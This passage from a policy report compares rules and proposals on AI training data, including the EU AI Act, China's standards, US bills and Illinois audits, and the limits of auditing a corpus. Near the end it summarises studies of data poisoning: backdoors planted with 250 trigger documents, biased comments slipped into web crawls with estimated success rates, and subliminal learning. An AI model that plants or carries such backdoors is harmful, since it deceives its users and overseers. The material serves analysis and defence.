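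Work on the standards is late. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from Europe's trade union confederation, reports that a related draft on risk management went to the Commission before public consultation on it had begun. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards body, still listed the drafts on data and bias as under development, though the standard on quality management had been published.

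The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, largely because the standards weren't ready. The duties had been due to start in August 2026, according to the Commission's research centre, JRC (2024). The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026). Article 10 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the listed sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products.

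### Why Article 10 misses general-purpose models

Article 10's standards for data depend on the intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Nobody can tell whether a web corpus represents the people a model will affect without knowing whether the model will rank nurses or write poems. The AI Act therefore gives general-purpose models separate duties, such as the public summary and a copyright policy, and none of these requires the training data to be accurate or representative.

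The article can still affect these models indirectly. If OpenAI sold recruitment software under its own name, it would have to comply with Article 10 as the provider of a high-risk system. If the nursing company built its software on an OpenAI model instead, the duty would fall on the nursing company, which controls its 60,000 applications but not the trillions of tokens OpenAI used. OpenAI would have to tell the company what type of data the model learned from, where the data came from and how OpenAI curated it. It is unclear how far the nursing company would be responsible for faults in OpenAI's data, which it could neither inspect nor change.

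The Chinese rules don't cover the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither offers its services in mainland China. No law in force therefore sets a quality threshold for the data used to train GPT or Claude.

### A label for health data

The European Health Data Space Regulation, adopted in 2025, will let researchers and companies apply to use health records from across the EU, including to train AI. National health data access bodies will decide on the applications. To help applicants judge whether a dataset is worth applying for, Article 78 creates a "data quality and utility label" with six elements.

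| Element | What the label covers |
|---|---|
| Documentation | Metadata, data dictionary, formats and source |
| Technical quality | Completeness, uniqueness, accuracy, validity, timeliness and consistency |
| Quality management | How mature the holder's processes are, including audits and checks for bias |
| Coverage | The period and population, how representative the sample is, and how long the average person appears in the data |
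| Access | How long new data takes to enter the dataset, and how long an approved user waits for it |
| Changes | Merged or added data, and links to other datasets |

The organisation that holds the data, such as a hospital or a disease registry, applies the label. It must do so if the EU or a member state helped fund collecting or processing the data. Otherwise, the label is optional. In countries where taxpayers fund most hospitals, this requirement could apply very widely.

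The holder must also give the access body enough documentation to verify the label. If the access body has reason to think a label is inaccurate, it must examine whether the dataset meets the label's quality requirements and revoke the label if it doesn't. This check is more independent than a company's own assessment because the access body has no stake in making the dataset look good, but it happens only when there is reason to doubt a label.

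The regulation leaves those quality requirements to the Commission, which has until 26 March 2027 to set the label's technical specifications. A cancer registry with no age recorded for a third of its patients might still get a label if the label disclosed the gap. Without minimum scores, the label would be closer to a disclosure rule than to the Chinese thresholds, although its contents would be much more specific than anything on the EU's form for general-purpose models. The Commission must also take account of Article 10 and any standards that support it, so delays to the AI standard could affect the health label.

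The rules on reusing health data, including the label, apply from 26 March 2029. For some kinds of data, such as genomic and clinical trial data, they apply from March 2031.

### How the three rules compare

| | Chinese standards | Article 10 | Health data label |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Share of illegal or harmful content | Relevance, representativeness, errors and completeness | Six elements, including completeness and coverage |
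| Pass mark | 5% limit per source; pass rates of 96% and 98% | None in the law | None in the regulation |
| First check | The company or a firm it hires | Usually the company; a third party for many products | The data holder |
| Outside check | The CAC tests the model and may inspect | National authorities can open the datasets | The access body, if it suspects an error |
| Main purpose | Controlling what public services generate | Protecting people whom a system affects | Helping users choose data |
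| Start | In use since 2024 | December 2027 or August 2028 | March 2029 |

These purposes explain much of why some of these standards are easier to measure than others. The Chinese government has a list of content it doesn't want, and a reader can count how often that content appears. Article 10 is about whether a system will treat people fairly in a particular setting, which depends on more than the data. The health label can report a weakness in the data and leave users to judge whether it matters.

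### Do numbers make better rules?

Numeric thresholds are easier to enforce. A company with 161 faulty items in a sample of 4,000 has failed, and its lawyers can dispute only whether particular items were faulty. If a regulator accuses the nursing company of using unrepresentative data, the company can argue about what "representative" means and how much is "sufficient". A regulator with few engineers may lose that argument or decide not to start it. With numeric thresholds, developers also know in advance how much work they have to do, and a second assessor can repeat the test.

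Critics usually object that thresholds favor what is easiest to count, and the Chinese standards are a good example. The Interim Measures call for truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity as well as lawful data, but the standards set percentage limits only for prohibited content, not for accuracy. The data standard requires companies to assess whether their data is authentic but sets no pass mark, and a method for evaluating the quality of fine-tuning data is optional. An assessor could read 4,000 lines of the text labeled Hawaiian in mC4, find that most of them were in Twi, and still pass the dataset, because the wrong language is not one of the listed risks.

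A company can also pass the automated test without having good data. TC260 expects companies to use classifiers both to filter the corpus and to assess it. If a company deletes everything its classifier flags and then runs the same classifier on 10% of what remains, it will score 100% however bad the classifier is. The manual test is better because people can notice what the classifier missed, though they check only a sample.

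Neither test lowers a company's score for deleting too much. The medicines company's filter, which removed the advice on what to do after an accidental overdose, could only have improved the company's score. The percentages also give every fault equal weight, so an image of child abuse counts the same as an insult. The links to suspected abuse material in LAION-5B were far too few to affect a pass rate of 96%.

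Some of these problems come from the particular numbers China chose. The Korean certificates apply percentages to accuracy and completeness. A regulator could also require a separate pass rate for each language, draw the sample itself, and test it with a classifier the company has never seen. Other problems would remain under any threshold. Nine hundred older applicants might be plenty for one recruitment system and far too few for another, so a fixed minimum would be arbitrary. Numerical limits are suitable for problems that would be faults in any dataset, such as known abuse images or missing licence records. For representativeness, requiring the company to justify its choice to someone who can inspect the data is better.

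Whether someone outside the company checks the data matters more than whether the rule contains a number. A 96% pass rate that a company measures, signs and files itself is little more than a precise claim about its own data. Article 10 of the EU AI Act is vague, but it could become the more demanding rule if national authorities use their right to inspect the datasets.

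## What has been proposed for frontier developers?

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor will check whether the company follows its own safety plan, which doesn't have to mention training data. Other proposals deal with the data directly, but most call only for records.

### Five duties for people who handle data

The broadest proposal is *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 paper by Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur. They argue that governments worried about dangerous AI have relied on controlling computing power and testing finished models, but could also act on training data. Their five main recommendations would put duties on everyone from the person who publishes a document to the company that trains on it.

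| Measure | Who would act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Canary tokens | Publishers of hazardous material, a regulator and developers | Publishers plant a unique string in the document and register it, the regulator tells developers, and developers delete any document that contains it |
| Filtering | Developers and other firms that process data | Remove malicious or harmful content before training, using criteria from government safety agencies |
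| Dataset reporting | Developers and data vendors | Report their pretraining and fine-tuning data to a government auditor |
| Dataset security | Developers and firms that gather data | Protect datasets from theft and tampering with encryption, access controls and security audits |
| Customer checks | Data vendors | Verify who is buying large or sensitive datasets and keep records of the sales |

Checking for canary tokens would take little computing power, because software can search even trillions of tokens of training data for an exact string. Hausenloy and colleagues see them as a way to catch copies, since the string is copied along with the document. But the string would be lost if a blogger summarised a dangerous method in other words, and might be lost if software extracted only the main text of a page. The scheme also needs publishers who know that their material is hazardous and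 want to keep it out of AI models, so people who share recipes for nerve agents on a forum are unlikely to register them.

Of the five proposals, only filtering would set a standard for everything in the corpus. Auditors with access to the data would check that the filters work. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that using language models to read a whole corpus can be expensive, and suggest using smaller, specialised models. At five cents per million tokens, reading the 8.14 trillion tokens of web text available for Olmo 3 would cost about $400,000, which a frontier developer can easily afford.

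Deciding what counts as harmful is harder. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that a model may need to see racist text to recognise racism, so they don't prescribe universal definitions and would require developers to explain their choices. This is in tension with their plan for government agencies to supply the criteria. They also cite the EU AI Act as a precedent for minimum standards in pretraining data, but Article 10 of the Act does not cover general-purpose models.

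How much power dataset reporting would give the government depends on whether the auditor receives the data or only a description of it. Hausenloy and colleagues first write that developers would disclose their datasets to the auditor, then say the reports should contain the datasets' sizes, sources, composition, filtering methods and major changes. An auditor with the full datasets could search them for a particular book or a known abuse image. If the auditor received only the listed details, it would have something closer to a confidential version of the EU's public summary.

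Hausenloy and colleagues expect companies to object on grounds of secrecy, and they expect governments to lack the expertise to evaluate the reports. They propose strict security for the reports and would exempt developers whose training runs cost less than a set amount. If the reports included the data itself, the government's store of frontier training data would be very attractive to thieves.

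The case for securing datasets is that someone who stole a developer's corpus could train a similar model. Better security could also deter tampering. In the medicines dataset, for example, a log of who changed what might have exposed the person who altered the painkiller answers. However, Hausenloy and colleagues know of few if any established defences against extracting training data from a finished model.

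The customer checks would copy the rules banks follow to prevent money laundering. A medicines company selling data would confirm each buyer's identity through an independent source and record the sale, so a regulator could find out which developers had bought the data. This would work for specialised datasets from commercial vendors, but not for Common Crawl, which gives its data away and has no customers to check.

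The plan would begin with canary tokens, then add reporting and customer checks. Filtering and dataset security would follow only "if necessary". This order keeps early costs low, but the government might spend years collecting reports on data without requiring anyone to clean it.

### Data is easy to copy and to make

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would be difficult to enforce. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre full of specialised chips, which is difficult to hide, but data needs only storage. As plain text, the 5.93 trillion tokens of the Olmo 3 mix would take up roughly 24 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. Anyone can also encrypt data and copy it easily, so no regulator can find every copy of a dataset once it leaks.

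Synthetic data makes enforcement harder still. Customer checks and canary tokens depend on data passing from a publisher to a developer, perhaps through a vendor. A developer that generates the text itself has no supplier for a regulator to question. Hausenloy and colleagues reason that a model that never learned how to make a weapon can't teach another model to do so, but this applies only to models the rules cover. Developers also tend to add safeguards after pretraining, so an early version of a model kept inside the company could still write dangerous text.

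In 2024 they did not think synthetic data could yet replace human writing. That judgement is already outdated, at least for the later stages of training, because models wrote at least 48% of the tokens in Olmo 3's second stage. A follow-up by Thakur and Hausenloy, *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data*, warns that synthetic data could help malicious actors, introduce biases and cause a model's values to drift. It proposes using other synthetic data to counter these problems. This could help a developer that wants a safer model, but it wouldn't expose a developer that was hiding its data.

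*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) makes a related argument against rules that apply only to very large models. A smaller model trained on the right data can match or beat a larger one, so a threshold based on size or computing power may miss a dangerous model. The paper calls for assessing each model together with its data and would then let the developer decide whether to shrink the model or prune the dataset. The criticism of thresholds is good and applies to the Illinois law, but the remedy is weaker because it leaves the final decision to the developer.

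### Restricting biological data by tier

Some biologists want to control a much narrower class of data. In *Science* in February 2026, researchers including Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University proposed five "Biosecurity Data Levels", numbered 0 to 4 and based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use when handling pathogens. Most biological data would be at level 0 and stay open to everyone. The higher levels would cover data that could teach an AI model, for instance, which changes make a virus spread more easily. Access rules would get stricter at each level, though approved researchers could still use the data in secure computing environments.

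The laboratories and databases that hold the data would do most of the work of restricting access to it. A frontier developer's crawler can't collect what was never on the open web, so nobody would need to inspect the developer's corpus to enforce the rule, which is a considerable advantage over mandatory filtering. But restricting data that laboratories have already published would achieve little, since other people hold copies.

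The main drawback is for medicine, because vaccine designers need some of the same data. Keeping most data at level 0 limits the harm. It also means the tiers would leave nearly all of a frontier developer's corpus unaffected, including its errors and any unlicensed books.

### A form for every dataset

The Transparency Coalition, an American advocacy group, wants developers to document all their training data in a common format. Its *How to Format an AI Training Data Declaration* provides a template with 16 fields for each dataset. They cover the dataset's name, owner, size and type, when the developer collected and used it, its licence, and whether it contains copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. If a dataset contains personal information, the developer must state whether people opted in and whether it anonymised the data.

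The coalition compares the declaration to a SOC 2 report, for which an accountant tests the controls a software or cloud company uses to protect its customers' data. The accountant applies criteria from the American accountants' professional body and gives an opinion. The declaration offers less assurance, because the developer fills in the form itself and there is no field for who checked the answers. The coalition hopes that third-party auditors will eventually verify the provenance and quality of the data.

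A developer that had bought the medicines dataset in good faith would enter "commercial license" and answer "no" to personal information, since the seller had removed the names. The form would not show that the answers were stolen. It also has no fields for errors, languages, harmful content or tampering, although the coalition calls the declaration a "mark of quality".

The form would still improve on the vague documents developers have posted under AB 2013, California's disclosure law. Developers would have to label each dataset as commercially licensed, proprietary, public domain or a "fair use claim", meaning that they rely on an exception in US copyright law. Few frontier developers would want to write "fair use claim" beside a collection of books, because the copyright holders could quote it in a lawsuit. The coalition therefore wants legislation to make such declarations compulsory,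 although it does not think they need government oversight.

### Training records in Congress

Two bills in Congress would help copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work. The TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in July 2025, would let them subpoena the developer. A novelist who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on one of their books would submit a sworn declaration to the clerk of a federal district court. The clerk would then issue a subpoena for copies of the novelist's works in the training data, or for records that identify those works with certainty. If the developer didn't comply, a court would presume that the developer had copied the book unless the developer proved otherwise.

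This is much closer to what a novelist needs than the EU's public summary, which can omit a small website. The presumption would also give developers a strong reason to keep searchable records. The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and House members introduced a companion bill in January 2026.

Developers can fairly object that the cost has no obvious limit, because millions of people own copyrights and each could demand a search. Their objection about secrecy is weaker here than it is against public disclosure, because a developer would tell each owner only about that owner's works, without having to reveal the rest of its corpus or the proportions of its sources.

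The CLEAR Act, which Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced in February 2026, would require developers to file a notice with the Copyright Office before releasing a model. The notice would describe the copyrighted works in the model's training data, and the office would keep a public database of notices. In the United States, copyright protects most original writing, including ordinary web pages, as soon as the author records it, so a notice that described every copyrighted work in a corpus like Olmo 3's could run to billions of entries. A notice that summarised them might be no more useful than the EU form.

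Neither bill would require anyone to improve the data.

### Illinois's annual audits

The Illinois law, SB 315, passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The audits apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

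The audit in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers compliance with Section 10, which requires a developer to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a transparency report with each new model. The framework must address ten topics, all connected to catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control, but training data is not one of them. The transparency report must state the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, but it need not describe the training data. The act mentions training data only when it defines a foundation model as one "trained on a broad data set".

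An audit could still cover training data if the developer makes promises about it. One of the ten topics is how the developer reduces catastrophic risks. If a company writes in its framework that it removes instructions for making pathogens from its corpus, it must do so, and the auditor must check. The auditor might then ask for the filter's error rate or a sample of what it let through. The law therefore gives companies some reason to leave data filtering out of their frameworks, since that avoids those questions.

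The cybersecurity section has the same gap. The framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and modification. It does not have to explain how the developer protects its datasets, although Hausenloy and colleagues recommended this. Someone could alter the model by poisoning its training data, without access to the weights.

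To address secrecy, the act gives the auditor broad access and the public much less. The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may require the auditor to work on site and may restrict note-taking and copying. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, but may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. State officials can request access to the report, but the act allows redactions there too.

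The cost of these audits is harder to assess because nobody has yet carried one out. According to FMG Law's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*, some industry groups still disputed the audit requirement after the bill passed. Developers must also share the state's costs of running the scheme. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of that, so skipping an expensive audit could cost less than paying for it.

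It is also unclear what a good audit would look like. The act calls for audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which exist for company accounts but are immature for AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports outside assessment but describes doing it effectively as "an open technical and policy challenge", because tests that measure what assessors want to know are so hard to design.

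### The argument over federal preemption

Companies also object to following a different law in every state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state rules. A federal law could end this by preempting, or overriding, the state laws. Without waiting for Congress, the Trump administration issued an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

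Differences between state laws are less of a problem for frontier safety than the word "patchwork" implies. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the laws in California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical definitions and requirements, except that only Illinois requires an audit. OpenAI has endorsed the three laws as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

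Illinois also allows a developer to comply with a designated federal law or guidance document instead of the state act, provided that the federal rules include independent audits at least roughly as demanding as the state's. Federal preemption without an audit requirement could remove the only compulsory annual audit that any state has imposed on frontier developers.

### Auditors in California and Virginia

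California has two new laws about auditors, but neither requires a frontier developer to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026 and also called for national rules, as Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*.

California's SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", the auditors it will recognise as expert in assessing AI risks. The agency must consult companies, academics and civil society groups. An earlier version, which the organisation Fathom sponsored, would have created a state commission on AI safety standards, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) drops the commission and states that developers do not need an audit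 to operate in California. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, the court may consider that the developer passed an audit but need not treat this as decisive.

The text does not mention training data. It defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. AB 2013 is a state law, so an audit of how a developer prepares its training-data summary would probably qualify. The auditor would check whether the company had a reliable way of producing the summary, but not the quality of the data. An earlier draft, in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*, would also have covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", which would have left more room for a future standard on data.

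AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit in California from January 2029 must register, and registered auditors must meet rules on independence. The law makes some exceptions for licensed accountants, whom another state board already supervises. Fairly Trained might not need to register if it continues to certify only consent, because California does not require developers to get consent for everything they train on.

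In 2025, the Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover all of that, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The big accounting firms could afford this, but a small specialist in training data might not be able to. Industry associations such as TechCA opposed a 2025 version of the bill, while Oakland Privacy and the Transparency Coalition supported it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 1405*.

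Virginia is at an earlier stage. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that HB 797 directed a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a bill, which legislators might consider in early 2027. The law does not establish audits or define their scope, but the commission could recommend a separate licence for auditors of training data.

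### Assurance levels and national bodies

The state laws contain little detail on how thorough an audit must be. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), where higher levels give more confidence in the findings. At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At AAL-4, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

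These levels measure the strength of the evidence and do not set a standard for data. An auditor checking safety and security claims would examine the training data if, for example, the company said it had removed material on making weapons, but would have no particular reason to verify that the medical answers in it were correct or the novels licensed.

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a national body to test frontier models before release. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) describes it as an independent organisation, funded by the industry and modelled partly on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. It would check for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. The tests could be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

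Hassabis wants predictable procedures to replace emergency interventions like the government's restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Three days after his proposal appeared, Bloomberg News reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The tests in Hassabis's plan would examine the finished model rather than its training data. This avoids most disputes about secrecy, because a tester can ask a model about pathogens without seeing the data. But a model could pass all three kinds of test even if it had been trained on stolen medical records.

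*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that government examiners should do all the verification at first because no healthy market of independent verifiers exists. Private firms would join later, one type of risk at a time, once officials had certified that enough capable firms existed. The plan would cover developers that cross the same computing threshold as in Illinois and spend at least $100 million a year on training.

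ARI also offers a compromise on preemption. Complying with a federal rule would satisfy a state rule only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. States could still go further than the federal rule. Since ARI bases its standards on what models can do and how companies behave, it proposes no federal rule on training data. AB 2013 would therefore survive, and states could still set standards for training data.

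### Which proposals would require better data?

| Proposal | Effect on training data |
|---|---|
| Mandatory filtering | Sets a quality standard for harmful content |
| Canary tokens | Requires developers to delete marked documents |
| Dataset security | Requires protection against tampering and theft |
| Biosecurity Data Levels | Keep some hazardous data from reaching developers |
| Dataset reporting and customer checks | Require records only |
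| Data declaration | Requires records only |
| TRAIN Act and CLEAR Act | Require records only |
| Illinois SB 315 | Neither, unless the developer's framework covers data |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Neither, though an audit could cover AB 2013 records |
| Virginia HB 797 | Neither |
| AI Assurance Levels | Neither, unless the company makes a safety or security claim about data |
| Hassabis's body and ARI's plan | Neither |

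The proposals that would mandate some form of data quality address harmful content or tampering. None would require a frontier developer's data to be accurate or to represent the people who use the model. This is probably because the proposals come from safety researchers, who want to prevent catastrophes, and copyright holders, who want to be paid. People who get bad answers because a model learned too little of their language have no comparable lobby.

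None of the proposals to mandate data quality has become law, but the audit laws have passed. Illinois could fairly easily extend its audits to training data by adding an eleventh topic to the safety framework, on how the developer filters that data and protects it from tampering. Auditors would then have to check whether the developer did what it described, though the change would not set a minimum standard for the data.

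## What can an auditor who holds the corpus establish?

Suppose Illinois added that eleventh topic, and a developer gave its auditor the whole training corpus, the filtering code and staff to explain both. Suppose also that the developer really did train on this corpus, which is hard to prove. In *Open-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) had to rework the arithmetic of training before outsiders could replay any step of a small model's run and get identical numbers.

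An auditor who holds the corpus could find a passage with known wording in seconds and measure a common fault in a few weeks. It would be nearly impossible to show that something rare is absent, and even reading the whole corpus would not prove that a model trained on it is safe.

### Searching for a known text

Scanning trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long, so search tools build an index first. One of them, infini-gram, sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so a search can go straight to the matching text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare a model's answers with all of the model's training data, 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Checking an answer of about 450 tokens took 4.5 seconds on average, on one machine with 40 terabytes of fast storage and no graphics chips.

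Infini-gram's index is about six times as large as the text. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a compressed version that is 44% the size of the text. They indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on a single server. If such a server rents for $13 an hour, that would cost about $16,000, so a frontier developer can't plausibly claim that indexing is too expensive. Searches are slower than with the original, taking under half a second for a short phrase and up to 25 seconds for a passage of 1,000 characters.

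Xu and colleagues used the tool to search for questions from 24 tests of language models. They cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and called it "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces appeared in the corpus. In DCLM-baseline, a public web dataset for training, 27.7% of the sampled questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU were dirty. Depending on the corpus, 1% to 3% of the dirty questions were false alarms. Most of these were very short questions, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which appeared in an unrelated dialogue.

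Missed matches are a bigger problem. The search is case-sensitive and finds only exact wording, so it can miss a question if a few words have changed. If a novelist searches for several distinctive sentences from a book, a match is nearly conclusive evidence that the text is in the corpus, though it may come from a long quotation in a review. Finding no match is weaker evidence that the book is absent, because the corpus might hold a badly scanned copy, a translation or a detailed summary. Liu and colleagues also warn that a match between a model's answer and a document does not show that the document caused the answer.

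Someone also has to supply the text to search for. In the medicines example, the auditor would soon find the 30,000 copied answers if the online pharmacy handed over its customer records. But if the pharmacy doesn't know about the theft, nobody will think to run the search. Lists of image hashes have the same limitation, as the LAION clean-up showed.

### Classifiers and duplicates

Auditors need a classifier to find faults that have no fixed wording. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used one to find text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The software first checked every document against a list of keywords and passed about 92% without further review. A small language model then classified the rest. The whole run took a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, and the classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the main model.

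Classifiers are therefore affordable, but their errors add up in a large corpus. If 250,000 documents out of a billion contain dangerous instructions, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents will flag 225,000 dangerous documents and about 10 million harmless ones. Only about one flagged document in 45 is dangerous. A developer might be willing to delete everything flagged, but 25,000 dangerous documents will remain among the 990 million that the classifier passed, or about one in 40,000. An auditor who wants to count them has to search the documents that passed.

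Keyword lists are even less precise. In the data that O'Brien and colleagues used for the last stage of training, their keyword list flagged 9.4% of documents, and the classifier then cleared nearly half of those.

Deduplication saves an auditor from reading the same page repeatedly, and when one bad document turns up, similar software can find its near-copies. It is less useful against someone who posts the same comment under thousands of different articles, because the full pages differ. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated such an attack in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* and found that removing duplicate documents did not change how many planted comments survived.

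### What a sample of 4,000 can show

A hypothetical auditor draws 4,000 documents at random from a corpus of one billion and has people read them. The sample size is the one in China's standards, and the corpus has about a quarter as many documents as the Olmo 3 mix. The example generously assumes that the readers never make a mistake.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 160 of the 4,000 are faulty. How many are faulty in the corpus? | 4% of 1 billion | About 40 million (34 to 46 million, allowing for sampling error) |
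| None of the 4,000 is faulty. How many could still be? | 3 ÷ 4,000 = 0.075% | Up to about 750,000 |
| Someone planted 250 documents. How likely is the sample to include one? | 4,000 × 250 ÷ 1 billion | About 0.1% |
| How many draws give a 95% chance of including one? | 1 − 0.05<sup>1/250</sup> = 1.2% of the corpus | About 12 million |

The second answer comes from the statistical rule of three. If a share *p* of the corpus is faulty, the chance of drawing 4,000 clean documents in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>4,000</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ 4,000, or 0.075%. An auditor who finds no faults can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 0.075%, which in a large corpus could still mean many faulty documents.

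Reading 12 million documents at one minute each would take 200,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. The auditor would need 46 million draws for the Olmo 3 mix, which has 3.87 billion documents. After finding one planted document, the auditor would still have up to 249 others to find.

Sampling is much better suited to faults whose damage is roughly proportional to how common they are. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data contained a share *ε* of corrupted tokens, then measured how much worse the poisoned model was at predicting clean text. The damage was roughly *Cε<sup>a</sup>*, where *C* and *a* changed with the model's size and the length of training.

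The exponent *a* matters to anyone setting a threshold. Halder and colleagues prove that *a* is generally 2 under standard smoothness conditions, in which case a tenfold cut in corruption reduces the damage a hundredfold. But their experiments gave exponents that weren't whole numbers, and *a* can be below 1 in a simplified model they solved exactly. If *a* were one half, the same cut would reduce the damage only about threefold. An auditor can estimate *ε* from a sample but can't tell how much harm the corruption does without knowing *a*, and finding *a* requires training models.

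### Poisoning with 250 documents

The figure of 250 planted documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to train the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

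The team trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 of these documents. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would have made large models much harder to attack.

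Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and when they poisoned fine-tuning data so that a model would obey harmful requests. In the fine-tuning experiment, using 100 times as much clean data made little difference.

The experiments don show that 250 documents can make a frontier model do anything an attacker likes. Random tokens are conspicuous, so an auditor who looked for them could find these particular documents with simple software. The team didn't test whether its backdoors survive the safety training that developers do before release, and further training on clean data gradually weakened the German one. More complicated behaviour might also take more documents. But the experiments do show that a low percentage of bad data doesn't guarantee safety, which undermines any standard that relies on a pass rate.

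An attacker would also have to get the documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds by inserting text into saved copies of web pages, to avoid spamming real sites. About 3.4% of the pages in their sample of Common Crawl had comment sections. The planted text survived extraction from the page 72% of the time, and 5.5% of the extracted pages passed the filters that Ai2 uses. Together these rates give a 0.13% chance of success per page, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would have to try about 190,000, which automated commenting software could easily do.

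They then trained small models on comments that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Pfizer and Moderna. These comments were much like the altered painkiller answers in the medicines dataset. The models became biased towards the favoured company. Fine-tuning on clean data removed more of this bias in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

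But Graf and colleagues set the amount of attacker text as a share of all tokens, and the lowest share they tried was 0.001%. In a corpus the size of the Olmo 3 mix, that would be over a million comments of the length they used. At their success rate, the attacker would have to post on nearly 900 million pages to get that many comments into the corpus. Swaying a frontier model's opinion of a company this way looks far harder than planting a simple backdoor, unless it too turns out to need only a small, fixed number of comments.

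### Traits that pass through innocuous data

Suppose the auditor could somehow read everything. Some harmful data would still get through, because nothing in it looks wrong.

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the best-known example in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment. Cloud's team told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained something other than numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it tended to say owls. The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for instance, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

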